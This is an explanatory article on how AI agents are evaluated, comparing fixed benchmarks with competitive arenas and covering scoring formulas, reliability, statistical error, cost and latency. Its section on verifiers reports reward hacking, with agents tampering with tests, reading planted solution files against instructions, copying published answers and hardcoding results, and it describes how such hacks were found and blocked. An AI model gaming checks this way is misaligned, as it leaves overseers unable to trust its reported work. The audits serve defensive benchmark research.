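# Fixed benchmarks and competitive arenas for evaluating AI agents

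## What each kind of test measures

An AI agent is a language model combined with software that lets it use tools and take many steps towards a goal. A chatbot returns one answer to one question, but an agent might read a bug report, open the project's files, change the code, run it and try again if it fails. Researchers test agents in two main ways. A fixed benchmark gives every agent the same tasks and scoring rules, and does not react strategically to any of them. A competitive arena puts several agents into one game, negotiation or attack, where each agent's result depends on what the others do. Both kinds of test often report results as percentages, but these percentages mean different things.

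### The parts of a test

The scaffold, which many developers call a harness, is the software around the model that supplies its prompts, tools and memory. Design Arena's *Agentic Harness* describes a typical one, used on a site where people vote on projects that models have built. The model works in a sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment) with a project folder, a command line and a set of tools. Every action it takes there is a tool call, such as editing a file or searching the web, so the testers can record a run and replay it.

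Any score reflects both the model and its scaffold. Design Arena gives all its models the same project template and core tools, which makes the models easier to compare. In *StarSkirmish Bench v0.2*, McPheeters (2026) instead ran each model in its developer's own command-line program. Such a ranking compares models together with their scaffolds, so a model's place may be partly due to a good scaffold.

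A task is a starting state plus a goal, such as a program with a known fault and the instruction to repair it. The verifier is the program or judge that decides whether the agent did the task correctly. For a repaired program, the verifier can be a set of automatic tests. An episode is one run from the starting state to the end. On a fixed benchmark, an episode usually has one agent and one task. In a competitive arena, it is a match or negotiation with at least two agents, and the rules of the game often determine the result without a separate judge, as when checkmate ends a chess game.

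### An average and a table

Write v(a,t) for the verifier's result when agent a attempts task t: 1 for success, 0 for failure, or something in between where the task allows partial credit. If D is the set of tasks, the benchmark estimates the average

S(a) = (1/|D|) × Σ v(a,t), summed over all tasks t in D,

where |D| is the number of tasks. Language models vary from run to run, so v(a,t) is strictly an expected value, which testers estimate from one attempt or from several.

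An arena first produces a table of payoffs P(a,b), the average result agent a gets against agent b. In chess, with a draw counted as half a point, P(a,b) and P(b,a) add up to 1. In a negotiation they need not, because both sides can gain from a deal or both can leave with nothing. Games with more than two players need a larger table. The table doesn't directly give a ranking, so the organisers summarise it. The simplest summary is each agent's mean payoff over all its opponents. Many arenas instead fit a rating such as Elo, which gives each agent one number for its strength.

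*Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) represents both kinds of test as matrices, and *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) describes the same two set-ups. A benchmark is an agent-versus-task matrix, with a row for each agent and a column for each task, while an arena is an agent-versus-agent matrix, with the same agents as both rows and columns. Testing another agent on a benchmark therefore adds a row without changing the others, whereas admitting one to an arena adds a row and a column, which gives every existing agent a new opponent to average over.

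An agent that solves 70 of 100 tasks on a fixed benchmark scores 70% no matter who else takes the test. In an arena, an agent's win rate also depends on its opponents. Suppose an agent wins 90% of its games against each of five opponents and 50% against each of five others, for a mean win rate of 70%. If five stronger agents enter and it wins only 20% of its games against each, its mean win rate falls to (5 × 90 + 5 × 50 + 5 × 20) / 15, or about 53%, even though neither the agent nor its earlier results have changed. If it had beaten the five newcomers 90% of the time instead, its mean win rate would have risen to about 77%.

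The benchmark score still depends on which 100 tasks somebody chose. If the maintainers added ten tasks that differed only in wording from one the agent already solves, its score would rise from 70 of 100 to 80 of 110, or 73%, with no gain in skill. Balduzzi and colleagues warn that biasing a task suite towards particular agents is "easy, and all too common". The task set D plays roughly the same role in a benchmark as the opponent pool, the set of agents against which a rating is computed, plays in an arena. But D changes only when its maintainers edit it, while an open arena's pool changes whenever somebody enters.

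An opponent in an arena reacts to what the agent does, and the agent reacts in turn, whereas a benchmark task is the same on every attempt. *Evaluating Language Model Agency through Negotiations* (2024), by Davidson, Veselovsky and colleagues at EPFL, the Swiss technical university, showed this effect by having agents bargain over a rental agreement for up to ten turns. Agents played against either a copy of the same model (self-play) or a different model (cross-play), and both sides scored zero if they failed to agree.

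Self-play fills the diagonal of the table, P(a,a). When the two sides' interests are directly opposed, it cannot show which models bargain well, because two copies of one model average half the available value each in the deals they complete. In that case the researchers looked instead at how often the talks ended in agreement. In cross-play the models seemed to copy each other's conduct. Those with poor results in self-play improved strongly, and the better ones did worse as a result. Claude-2, an Anthropic model from 2023, was very bad at keeping to the word limits when it negotiated with itself but much better when it negotiated with other models. These models are old, and the size of the effect may well differ today. Still, the result is a good reason to doubt that solo runs can predict P(a,b), because a may behave differently with b than it does alone.

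### Three things called an arena

At least three kinds of test have "arena" in their names. In a competitive arena, agents affect one another during the episode. In chess, for example, one agent's move changes the position the other has to play.

The best-known preference arena is Chatbot Arena, on the site now called Arena. A user types a prompt, sees two anonymous answers and picks the better one. Arena turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each competitor a single strength and predicts win probabilities from the differences in strength. Although the site calls these comparisons battles and the scores resemble chess ratings, neither model sees or can respond to the other's answer, so the choice of rival doesn't affect what either one writes. The same is true of Design Arena, where two models separately build a project from the same prompt, and of *Computer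 Agent Arena*, where people compare agents that operate a computer.

Arena's Agent Mode is harder to classify. Arena's *Empowering Users to Get More Done With Agent Mode* describes it as a service that takes on a whole job, such as building a website or researching a topic, plans the work, and uses web search, a command line and other tools. The leaderboard based on these sessions went live on 4 June 2026, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*. Arena's user guide says that the site sends each session to one randomly chosen model, and the user works with that model alone, sometimes over hundreds of turns. There are therefore no battles between agents or votes on pairs of results.

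The scores come from what happens in the session. Since a revision of 18 November 2026, four signals count: whether users confirm that the task is done, whether they praise the agent more than they complain, whether the agent responds well to corrections, and how reliably it uses the command line. For each signal, Arena estimates how much better or worse sessions go with a given model than with the average model:

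effect(a) = E[Y | a] − the mean of E[Y | b] over all models b,

where Y is the outcome of a session and E[Y | a] its expected value when model a does the work. The headline score is the average effect across the signals. Random assignment makes the comparison fair, much as it does in a drug trial, because users cannot steer the hard jobs to one model. The volume is large, with 160,480 tasks in one week that Arena analysed.

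How a signal is defined matters as much as the sample. Until the end of September 2026, Arena scored responsiveness to correction only on turns that followed a correction. A model therefore had more chances to pass if it made more mistakes, and got no credit for being right the first time. Arena now scores every turn it can judge.

Agent Mode is thus not quite a preference arena, since nobody sees two agents' outputs side by side, and it is certainly not a competitive one. As in competitive arenas, though, the scores change when the field changes. Suppose three models' users confirm success in 60%, 50% and 40% of sessions. The average is 50%, so the best model scores +10 points. If a fourth model arrives at 90%, the average rises to 60% and the former leader scores 0. Arena likens this to chess getting harder when a smarter competitor enters, but the comparison is slightly misleading. A new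 chess player makes the games harder for opponents, while a new model in Agent Mode raises the average that Arena subtracts without making the users' jobs any harder. A score that changes with the field therefore doesn't prove that an arena is competitive. An arena is competitive if swapping one agent for another changes what its rivals face during the episode.

The word "arena" also appears on plain leaderboards. Kombiverse Labs' *About Agent Arena* (2026) describes a site where agents earn badges and climb ranks, but software and language models score them against standardised checklists. Because the site could score any agent with no other agent present, it is a fixed benchmark with a ranking added.

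Some tests have features of both benchmarks and arenas. In StarSkirmish, McPheeters gives each language model one hour to write a bot, a program that plays the strategy game *StarCraft: Brood War*. The model's score is its bots' win rate against a roster of mostly human-written bots. The opponents react during a game, as in any arena. But as long as the roster stays the same, each opponent serves as a task in D, and a model's score doesn't change when another model joins the test. The roster is also hard enough to leave room for models to improve. In October 2026, the leading model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, won only 7% of its games against the three strongest human-written bots.

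### From Axelrod to Game Arena

Head-to-head tests of programs are much older than language models. Around 1980 the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited people to submit programs for the iterated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players repeatedly choose to cooperate or defect. Mutual cooperation earns each player 3 points and mutual defection 1, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player nothing. Every program played every other program, a copy of itself and a player that chose at random. Axelrod ranked the programs by average payoff, which is the row average of the table P. The first tournament drew 14 entries and the second 63. Tit for Tat, which cooperates first and then repeats the opponent's last move, won both. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, got the surviving code running again and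 replayed the second event 25,000 times. Tit for Tat won 63% of the replays. When they added 209 other strategies, the best original entry, which was not Tit for Tat, came 16th. Tournaments for chess programs began in 1970, and an annual competition for poker programs began in 2006. Chess and Go programs eventually became so much stronger than people that only other programs could really test them, as Balduzzi and colleagues remark of such agents.

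With language-model agents, testing at first shifted towards task suites. Two appeared in 2023: SWE-bench, a set of real bug reports and requests from software projects, and WebArena, which is a fixed benchmark despite its name and sets errands on working copies of websites. The EPFL negotiations of January 2024 were an early return to head-to-head play, and on 4 August 2025 Google DeepMind and Kaggle, Google's platform for data-science competitions, launched Kaggle Game Arena. Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* gave the reasons: models may remember benchmark answers from their training data, scores near 100% no longer separate the leaders, and human votes are subjective, whereas a game has a clear winner and gets harder as the opponents improve. The opening event, which Chess.com previewed in *Which AI Model Is The Best At Chess?* (2025), was a knockout among eight models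 on 5–7 August. OpenAI's o3 beat xAI's Grok 4 by 4–0 in the final, as Chessdom's *o3 OpenAI wins Kaggle Game Arena AI Exhibition Chess* reported. A knockout fills in very little of the table P, so the organisers based the lasting ranking on separate games in which every model met every other. Google had announced over a hundred games per pair; the organisers' later figure, in Chessdom's *AI models chess rating list published* (2025), was 40 or more. The same list put o3 at an estimated 1686 on the human rating scale, about the level of a club player, when the leading championship for chess engines required an estimated 3000 for entry. In February 2026 Game Arena added poker and Werewolf, a game of hidden roles and persuasion, because chess, unlike the real world, is a game of perfect information, as Kelly (2026) explained in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*.

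## Accuracy and completion on fixed tasks

Terminal-Bench 2.0 is a fixed benchmark for agents that work through a computer's command line. It has 89 tasks from fields such as software engineering, security and scientific computing, and people wrote and checked each one by hand. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) lists four parts of each task: a written instruction, a container (a sandbox with the necessary files and programs), a set of automatic tests, and a reference solution that shows one valid way to do the task.

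### From task to score

*Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in the Terminal-Bench family in which the agent must repair a faulty calculation in Astropy, a Python library for astronomy. The testing software starts a fresh container and gives the agent the instruction. With Terminus 2, the scaffold supplied with the benchmark, the model types a command into a terminal, reads the output and chooses the next command (*Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement*, 2026). The run ends when the agent stops or its time runs out.

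The score depends on the end state, meaning the files and settings that the agent leaves behind. The verifier, here a set of automatic tests, checks that state and returns 1 or 0. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) reports that each agent attempts each task five times, so a full test of all 89 tasks takes 445 runs. An agent that repairs Astropy in three of five runs gets 0.6 for that task, and its benchmark score is the mean of its task scores.

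Accuracy is the share of answers or checks that an agent gets right, while completion rate is the share of tasks that reach the required end state. Suppose three tasks have ten checks each, and an agent passes 10, 9 and 8 of them. Its accuracy is 90% (27 of 30 checks), but it completed only one of the three tasks. An all-or-nothing verifier reports only the completion rate. That suits software repair, since a program that fails one test in ten is still broken, but it doesn't show how close the agent came. Finishing a run also doesn't necessarily mean completing the task, because an agent can stop and report success when the result is wrong.

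Testers also have to decide what to do with runs that crash. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), which tests agents on business workflows, counts system errors as failures. In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026) retried crashed runs twice and left out those that still crashed. Fewer than 2% of their runs had crashed, so the choice hardly affected the scores. But if ten runs in a hundred crash and the agent solves 63 of the other 90, it scores 63% under the first rule and 70% under the second.

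### Repeated attempts

When an agent attempts the same task k times, pass@k is the probability that at least one attempt succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. For an agent with an 80% chance of success on each of eight independent attempts, pass@8 is 1 − 0.2⁸, or more than 99.999%, and pass^8 is 0.8⁸, or about 17%. This agent would therefore serve a user who can retry and keep the best result much better than one who needs eight correct results in a row.

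In practice nobody knows the true chance, so testers make n attempts, count c successes and estimate

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

for each task, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, and is zero if b is larger than a. They then average over the tasks.

These estimates can be very noisy. *AgentWorld* (2026) gives the example of an agent that succeeds in 8 of 10 trials. The formula puts its pass^8 at 2.2%, because only one of the 45 ways to choose eight trials from ten contains nothing but successes. An agent with a true 80% chance of success on each trial has a pass^8 of about 17%, and the formula gives that figure on average over many sets of ten trials. But a single set can miss by a wide margin. The same agent will sometimes succeed in nine trials, which gives an estimate of 20%, or in all ten, which gives 100%. *AgentWorld* treats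 2.2% as the chance that eight users in a row will have a good experience, which is too confident for an estimate from ten trials.

The formula also gives zero whenever an agent has fewer than k successes, which makes weak agents look alike on hard tasks. *One Success Isn't Reliability* therefore uses (c/n)^k, with 20 trials per task. This distinguishes weak agents better but overestimates pass^k on average. With ten trials, an agent with a true 80% chance of success on each trial would get a mean estimate of about 29% for pass^8, when the true value is about 17%.

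Agents with the same average score can also differ in how their successes are spread across tasks. An agent with an 80% chance on every task has a pass^8 of 17%. An agent that always solves four tasks in five and never solves the fifth has the same average but a pass^8 of 80%, and its users can learn which tasks not to give it. Real agents fall in between. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, tested one agent on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, a checked subset of SWE-bench. It had a pass@1 of 34.4%, a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%. With a 34.4% chance on every task, its pass@5 would have been about 88% and its pass^5 about 0.5%. The agent evidently solved some tasks almost every time and others almost never.

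The choice of measure can change which model ranks first. In *Bank-World* (2026), three models attempted 25 banking tasks eight times each. Grok solved 20 tasks at least once (pass@8), Gemini 19 and Opus 17. But Opus solved six tasks on all eight attempts (pass^8), Grok one and Gemini none, so Opus ranked last on pass@8 and first on pass^8. With so few tasks, the three-task gap between Grok and Opus on pass@8 could easily be due to chance.

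### The margin of error

How large such luck can be depends on the number of tasks and the number of attempts. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, separate the two. For M tasks with N attempts at each,

variance of the score = (τ² + W/N) / M,

where τ² measures how much the agent's true chance of success, p, varies from task to task, and W is the average of p(1 − p), the variance between attempts at the same task. With one attempt per task, the standard error simplifies to √(S(1 − S)/M), where S is the expected score. For a score of 70% on 50 tasks, this is 6.5 percentage points. The usual 95% interval then runs from about 57% to 83%.

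Running more attempts per task usually reduces the standard error less than adding tasks does. Suppose an agent has a 95% chance of solving each of two-thirds of the tasks and a 20% chance of solving each of the rest, for a mean of 70%. With 50 tasks, making five attempts per task instead of one would reduce the standard error from 6.5 to 5.3 points, and unlimited attempts would only reduce it to 5.0. Using 200 tasks with one attempt each would reduce it to 3.2.

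This calculation treats the 50 tasks as a random sample of the work an agent might face. If we only want to measure how well the agent does on those 50, τ² drops out and repetition helps much more. In the same example, five attempts per task cut the standard error from 4.1 points to 1.8. Neither calculation accounts for the error from a badly chosen set of tasks, and benchmark designers rarely choose tasks at random.

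*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) introduced HAL, a common testing system that includes two benchmarks of 50 tasks each. Ndzomga notes that HAL's data mostly have one run per task, so differences of a few points on the 50-task benchmarks mean very little.

Larger benchmarks have the same problem to a lesser degree. Bjarnason and colleagues ran 12 combinations of model, scaffold and settings ten times each on SWE-bench Verified, for a total of 60,000 task attempts. The best and worst of the ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the combination. Scores still varied at a temperature of zero, the setting meant to remove randomness from the model's choice of words, because rounding and the way servers group requests can still change the output. A small early difference then leads the agent to take different steps later. A model that beats its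 predecessor by two or three points in a single run may therefore be no better.

### Accuracy has risen faster than reliability

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) asked whether agents have become more dependable as their scores have risen. The Princeton team tested 15 models released from early 2024 to mid-2026 on two benchmarks. They used GAIA, a set of 165 questions that require web research and work with files, and the airline tasks of τ-bench, which simulates customer service. Each agent tried every task five times. The team also reworded instructions, made tools fail, changed data formats and asked the agents how confident they were.

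Their measure of consistency is the average of (2p̂ − 1)² over all tasks, where p̂ is the share of the five runs that succeed. A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0.04 if it succeeds three times in five. An agent that fails every task also scores 1, so the measure needs to be read alongside accuracy. With only five runs per task, the lowest expected score is 0.2 rather than zero, for an agent with an even chance of success on every task.

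Accuracy rose steadily over the 24 months, but overall reliability improved only moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Consistency stayed low for all models, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Most agents coped well with failing tools and changed formats. Rewording an instruction without changing its meaning hurt performance more, but the effect varied greatly between models.

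Rabanser and colleagues accept that an agent that solves every task is also perfectly consistent. They argue that reliability still needs separate attention, because current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks and benchmark makers keep setting harder ones. This seems right for anyone deciding whether to use an agent today. The size of the gap is less certain, since the study used only two benchmarks and one scaffold for each.

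### Tasks that anyone can reopen

A practical advantage of fixed tasks is that people can trace a failure to one task, run it again from the same starting state and find out whether the agent or the task was at fault. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, including wrong answer keys and ambiguous instructions, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26. Accuracy was clearly higher on this cleaned set. The agents also looked less overconfident, because confident, correct answers were no longer marked wrong due to errors in the answer key. Terminal-Bench's maintainers made similar repairs to 28 of its 89 tasks for version 2.1.

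An agent's score on fixed tasks also doesn't depend on other agents, but it is harder to predict for new scaffolds than a ranking is. Ndzomga tried to predict agents' full scores on eight benchmarks from a subset of the tasks. For scaffolds absent from the earlier data, the best predictions explained 65% of the variation in scores, compared with 90% in the easiest test. The best predicted rankings still ordered about nine in ten pairs of agents correctly.

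### When the verifier is wrong

A wrong answer key makes correct work fail. A verifier can also pass an agent that never did the work, for example because the agent tampered with the tests or found the answer in a file. Researchers call this reward hacking.

*Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, June 2026) audited 1,968 tasks from five collections for terminal agents, including Terminal-Bench 2.0. The researchers gave three leading models each task's instruction and told them to get past the verifier without doing the work. The models could not read the verifier's code. A language model classed 75% of the 4,848 passing runs as hacks. The researchers checked the first 49 affected tasks by hand and found no false alarms. In total, 323 tasks (16%) could be passed without doing the work, including 13 of the 89 in Terminal-Bench 2.0.

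In October an overlapping team, Zeng and colleagues, published higher figures: 409 of 1,860 tasks (22%), and 47 of the 89 in Terminal-Bench 2.0 (53%). Both teams told the agents to look for shortcuts, used the same three models and reported the same 3,632 hacks, so the two audits appear to count the same set of runs. Both found 238 affected tasks from SETA, the source of most of the hackable tasks in June. The increase comes entirely from the Terminal-Bench family, where the count rose from 85 to 171. Some collections in that family overlap, so a different way of removing duplicates might explain the change, but Zeng and colleagues give no reason for it. For now, 15% and 53% are best read as two uncertain estimates for Terminal-Bench 2.0, not as a sign that the benchmark got worse between June and October.

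In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) used an auditing agent called BenchJack to examine ten popular agent benchmarks. It found 219 flaws and earned near-perfect scores on nine of the benchmarks, including Terminal-Bench, without solving a single task. Its exploits had to go through the official test procedure and use only actions available to a model during a normal run.

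BenchJack's rate is so much higher mainly because it reads the benchmark's code first. An auditor with the code can look for one design flaw that affects every task, such as running the tests in a container that the agent controls, while an agent that knows only the instruction has to find a weak spot in each task. Measurements by Zeng and colleagues on 102 Terminal-Bench tasks support this explanation. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro got past the original verifiers in 23% of attempts without their code and in 83% with it. The attacker's ability also matters, since Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, a stronger attacker, succeeded in 70% of attempts without the code.

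The cheating in all three audits was deliberate, so they show how easily a verifier can be fooled but not how often this happens in ordinary runs. Roth and colleagues came closer to measuring that frequency. They left the solution and tests in a folder inside each Terminal-Bench container, with a note there asking agents not to explore it, and recorded every access. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol opened the planted files on about a third of the tasks, and on about a sixth when given a general warning against unintended shortcuts. Gemini 3.1 Pro opened them on nearly half the tasks, and more often with the warning. Scores from ordinary runs can therefore include some hacks even when nobody told the agent to cheat.

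### Repairing verifiers

Zhong and colleagues propose automating the repair with three agents. A hacker tries to pass the verifier without doing the task. A fixer reads the successful attack and changes the verifier to block it. A solver then attempts the task honestly, and if it fails, the system throws out the change. The cycle repeats until the hacker finds no more attacks or the budget runs out. During repairs the hacker may read the verifier's code, which helps a cheap model build defences against stronger ones.

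Zeng and colleagues added two safeguards in October. They moved the tests into a separate container that receives only the files the agent was supposed to produce, and replayed known honest solutions after every change. The table shows attacks by stronger models that had neither hints nor the verifier's code.

| Study and benchmark | Attacking model | Successful attacks, before → after | Honest attempts passed, before → after |
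|---|---|---|---|
| Zhong and colleagues, KernelBench | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% → 0% | 98% → 98% |
| Zhong and colleagues, 77 Terminal-Bench tasks | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 39% → 17% | 76% → 65% |
| Zeng and colleagues, 102 Terminal-Bench tasks | Claude Opus 5 | 69.9% → 12.1% | 93.1% → 91.2% |

KernelBench, which asks agents to write fast programs for graphics processors, is the easiest case because its tasks share one verifier. The success rate of attacks based on publicly known exploits fell from 62% to 0%, but the final verifier also rejected every honest attempt until a further repair relaxed its rules. To save effort, the researchers had replaced the solver with the reference solution, which did not use the standard method for submitting such programs, so no one noticed when the fixer blocked that method. On Terminal-Bench, the solver was present, but the new verifiers still rejected some honest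 work. The October version largely avoided this problem.

One repair is seldom enough, as the Astropy task shows. The first changes stopped agents from replacing the tests. The hacker then interfered with the code that compares results, and later with test completion, and the fixer closed each route in turn. Opus 5 exploited a version that had gone through one round of repair in all three attempts, but failed in all three against the final version, even with access to the verifier's code.

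Across all 102 tasks, however, Opus 5 still beat the repaired verifiers in 63% of attempts when it could read their code, down from 99%. Wang and colleagues also found that patches stopped the original exploit on almost every benchmark, but a fresh audit often revealed another. Three rounds of repair brought the share of hackable tasks below 10% on four benchmarks with better basic designs, and to zero on WebArena and OSWorld, a test of desktop computing. Some tasks need to be redesigned. In one, the agent must overwrite a file several times so that nobody can recover it, but from inside the container the result looks the same as ordinary deletion.

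### What the score leaves out

Even a sound verifier usually checks the result, not how the agent reached it. Kapoor and colleagues made 21,730 runs with nine models on nine benchmarks for HAL, which also records costs. They used language models to search a selection of the logs for shortcuts, errors and harmful actions, then checked a sample of the flagged cases by hand. This check can catch false alarms but not cases the search missed.

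In eight cases on AssistantBench, a set of web-research tasks, agents found the official answer online, either in the published dataset or in a research paper. This kind of cheating during the test is different from remembering an answer from training. On two scientific programming benchmarks, some agents wrote plausible results directly into their programs to pass the tests.

Other logs contained actions that would have done harm outside a test, such as booking a flight with the wrong credit card. Web benchmarks give the same zero to an agent that declines to answer and to one that leaks a user's card details while attempting the task. A company choosing between two agents with equal scores could care more about that difference than about several points of accuracy.

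The logs also showed that some failures were not simply the agent's fault. On three benchmarks, agents encountered at least one obstacle, such as a crashed browser or a missing file, in roughly 40% of the tasks they failed, though the obstacle may not have caused the failure. AssistantBench's instructions were to leave the answer blank if the agent could not find the information, but the scaffold's instructions were to return an answer anyway. One scaffold from τ-bench's official code included real test tasks among its worked examples. Kapoor and colleagues discovered this only after paying for the runs, and excluded the results.

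## Cost and latency in both kinds of test

Kapoor and colleagues still had to pay for the runs they excluded, because model providers charge for every request. Providers bill by the token, a piece of text roughly as long as a short word. Agents use many tokens because most scaffolds send the model the whole history of the run again at every step. If each step adds 1,000 tokens to the history, a 50-step run sends the model about 1.3 million tokens in total, and a 100-step run about 5 million.

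### The price of a run

Providers make this repetition cheaper by caching (storing) text that the model has already processed. Reading text from the cache costs less than processing it afresh, though some providers charge extra for putting it there. Srinivasan and Menzies (2026), in *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks*, calculate the cost of one call to a model as

C = (I − R − W) × p_I + R × p_R + W × p_W + O × p_O

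where I is the number of input tokens, R the number of those read from the cache, W the number written to it, and O the number of output tokens. Each p is the price of one token of that kind. The cost of a run is the sum over all its calls.

A model call might have 50,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens, with 40,000 of the input tokens read from the cache and 5,000 written to it. If a million tokens cost $2 as ordinary input, $0.20 as cache reads, $2.50 as cache writes and $8 as output, the call costs 3.85 cents. Without a cache, it would cost 10.8 cents.

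Mistakes in this sum can be large. Srinivasan and Menzies recalculated the cost of 333 HAL runs from the token logs. The typical published figure matched theirs, but about one in twenty was at least five times as high. In the worst case, the leaderboard's figure was 11.7 times theirs ($489.29 against $41.76), apparently because the software had counted cached tokens twice. Another 16 runs, all with OpenAI's o3, looked five times too expensive because HAL had recorded them at prices that OpenAI later cut by 80%. A published cost therefore means little without the date of the price list. The formula also leaves out hosting, paid tools and the time people spend checking the agent's work.

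### Drawing a Pareto frontier

A chart of accuracy against cost shows which agents are worth considering. An agent is on the Pareto frontier if no other agent is both at least as accurate and cheaper. Suppose agent A solves 40% of tasks for $10, B solves 45% for $20 and C solves 60% for $30. All three are on the frontier. A fourth agent that solves 42% for $25 is not, because B solves more tasks for less money.

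Kapoor and colleagues draw the frontier more strictly, keeping only the agents that no split of tasks between other agents can beat (in geometric terms, the convex hull). This rule excludes B, because a user who sent half the tasks to A and half to C would expect to solve 50% for $20, which beats B.

HAL's 21,730 runs cost about $40,000 and covered coding, web navigation, scientific research and customer service. The most expensive model tested on each benchmark was on the cost-accuracy frontier in only one of nine cases. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, one of the cheapest models, was on it in seven. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and the charts go out of date when prices change. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 was on the frontier for one of eight benchmarks when the team measured cost in dollars, and for three when they counted tokens. A buyer needs the dollar chart, but the token chart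 is a better measure of how efficiently an agent works.

The team also tested whether models are more accurate with more reasoning, meaning text that a model generates to think a problem through before it acts. They ran four models at a lower and a higher reasoning setting, in 36 pairs of runs. In 21 pairs, accuracy at the higher setting was the same or lower. The paper's summary says that more reasoning reduced accuracy in most runs, which overstates the result because the 21 pairs include ties. If reasoning made no difference, chance would put somewhat more than half of the pairs in this group, and 21 of 36 is 58%. The result is a good reason not to assume that extra reasoning will help, but it is weak evidence of harm. The higher setting was also modest for the Claude models, at 4,096 tokens.

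Scaffolds also affect cost. On Online Mind2Web, a set of tasks on live websites, one combination of model and scaffold cost $171 and another cost $1,577, though their accuracies differed by only two percentage points. Kapoor and colleagues present this as an effect of the scaffold, but the two combinations also used different models, so some of the gap may come from the models' prices and behavior.

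### Is the more expensive agent really better?

Moving up a frontier means paying more for a higher score, and the higher score may be luck. Srinivasan and Menzies examined 35 such steps, each from one agent on the frontier to the next more expensive one, on seven of HAL's benchmarks. They used McNemar's exact test, which compares two agents on the same tasks. It ignores tasks that both agents solve or both fail, because these say nothing about which agent is better. If the agents were equally good, each remaining task would be like a coin toss. When all m remaining tasks favour the same agent, the probability of so one-sided a result is

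p = 2 × (1/2)^m.

A five-task lead gives a p-value of 6.25% at best and a six-task lead gives 3.1%, so an agent must lead by at least six tasks to meet the usual 5% standard. The smallest detectable lead on n tasks is therefore 6/n, or 12.5 percentage points for the 48 tasks in the SWE-bench comparison. The lead usually has to be larger, since each agent tends to solve some tasks that the other fails. Srinivasan and Menzies also tightened the standard because, with so many comparisons (561 pairs on SWE-bench alone), some pairs would otherwise pass by chance.

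This test left 27 of the 35 steps unresolved, meaning it did not show that the more expensive agent was better. On SWE-bench, the top run cost $170.78 and scored 14.6 points, or seven tasks, higher than a run that cost $34.16, but the difference was not statistically significant. If the top run had beaten the cheaper one on nine tasks and lost to it on two, p would be 6.5% even before the correction. The exception among the seven benchmarks was USACO, a set of 307 competitive programming problems, where all four steps passed the test.

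Srinivasan and Menzies warn against concluding that the $34 agent is just as good, because they could be reasonably confident that the true difference was under 10 points for only 4.8% of the SWE-bench pairs. At face value, the top run solved seven more issues for an extra $137, or about $20 each, which many companies would pay. But 48 tasks are too few to show whether the top agent is better. Srinivasan and Menzies estimate that the true gap would have to be about 21 points for a benchmark this size to have a four-in-five chance of detecting it.

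### Spending less on the comparison

Running all 34 SWE-bench configurations on all 48 tasks cost $5,400. Srinivasan and Menzies replayed the recorded results to simulate cheaper ways to choose an agent. Their target was to pick, 80% of the time, an agent within the user's price limit that the test could not distinguish from the best agent within that limit. The best method, successive halving, reached this target for $354, or 6.6% of the full cost. It spends a similar amount on every agent, drops the weaker half, and repeats with the rest.

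This target is easy to meet when a benchmark separates agents poorly. On SciCode, a set of scientific programming problems, no two runs differed significantly, so any affordable choice counted as a success. A stricter measure is how often the method finds the top scorer. With a quarter of the full budget, it did so 60.5% of the time on SWE-bench, and its choices scored 1.4 points below the best on average. The simulation also assumed the tester knows each task's cost before running it. Without that knowledge, successive halving was the cheapest method on four of the seven benchmarks. With it, successive halving was cheapest on six and tied on the seventh.

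Testers can also use fewer tasks. Ndzomga proposes keeping only tasks that 30–70% of earlier agents solved, since tasks that nearly everyone solves or fails hardly affect the ranking. This cut the number of tasks by 44–70% and largely preserved the order of the agents. But the remaining tasks can give a misleading estimate of cost. On SWE-bench, Srinivasan and Menzies found that the hardest tasks cost $4.38 per attempt and medium-difficulty tasks $2.59, probably in part because agents keep trying when they are stuck. An estimate from medium-difficulty tasks alone was about 20% too low. Adding a small random sample of tasks, used only to estimate cost, removed nearly all of this error.

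A third option is to stop a run partway through. Huang and Shen (2026), in *ParEvalLayer*, replayed finished evaluations to find out when partial results would support the same verdict on two agents as the full set. On three benchmarks, including OSWorld and τ-bench, 15–25% of the tasks were enough, but SWE-bench Verified needed 90%. When they cut off Terminal-Bench runs by elapsed time instead, too many comparisons remained undecided even at 95% of the full time. They judged early stops by whether they agreed with the finished benchmark, so an early stop can at best reproduce that benchmark's verdict, including any error in it.

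### Measuring latency

Latency is the time a user waits. For an agent, it is the sum over all steps of

waiting for the provider + reading the input + (output tokens ÷ tokens per second) + running the tools.

Suppose an agent takes 30 steps and writes 600 tokens in each. At 60 tokens per second, writing takes 10 seconds per step. If reading the input takes another 2 seconds per step and running the tools takes 3, the run lasts seven and a half minutes. If the provider is busy and generates tokens at half that speed, the run lasts twelve and a half minutes, although its steps, cost and result are the same.

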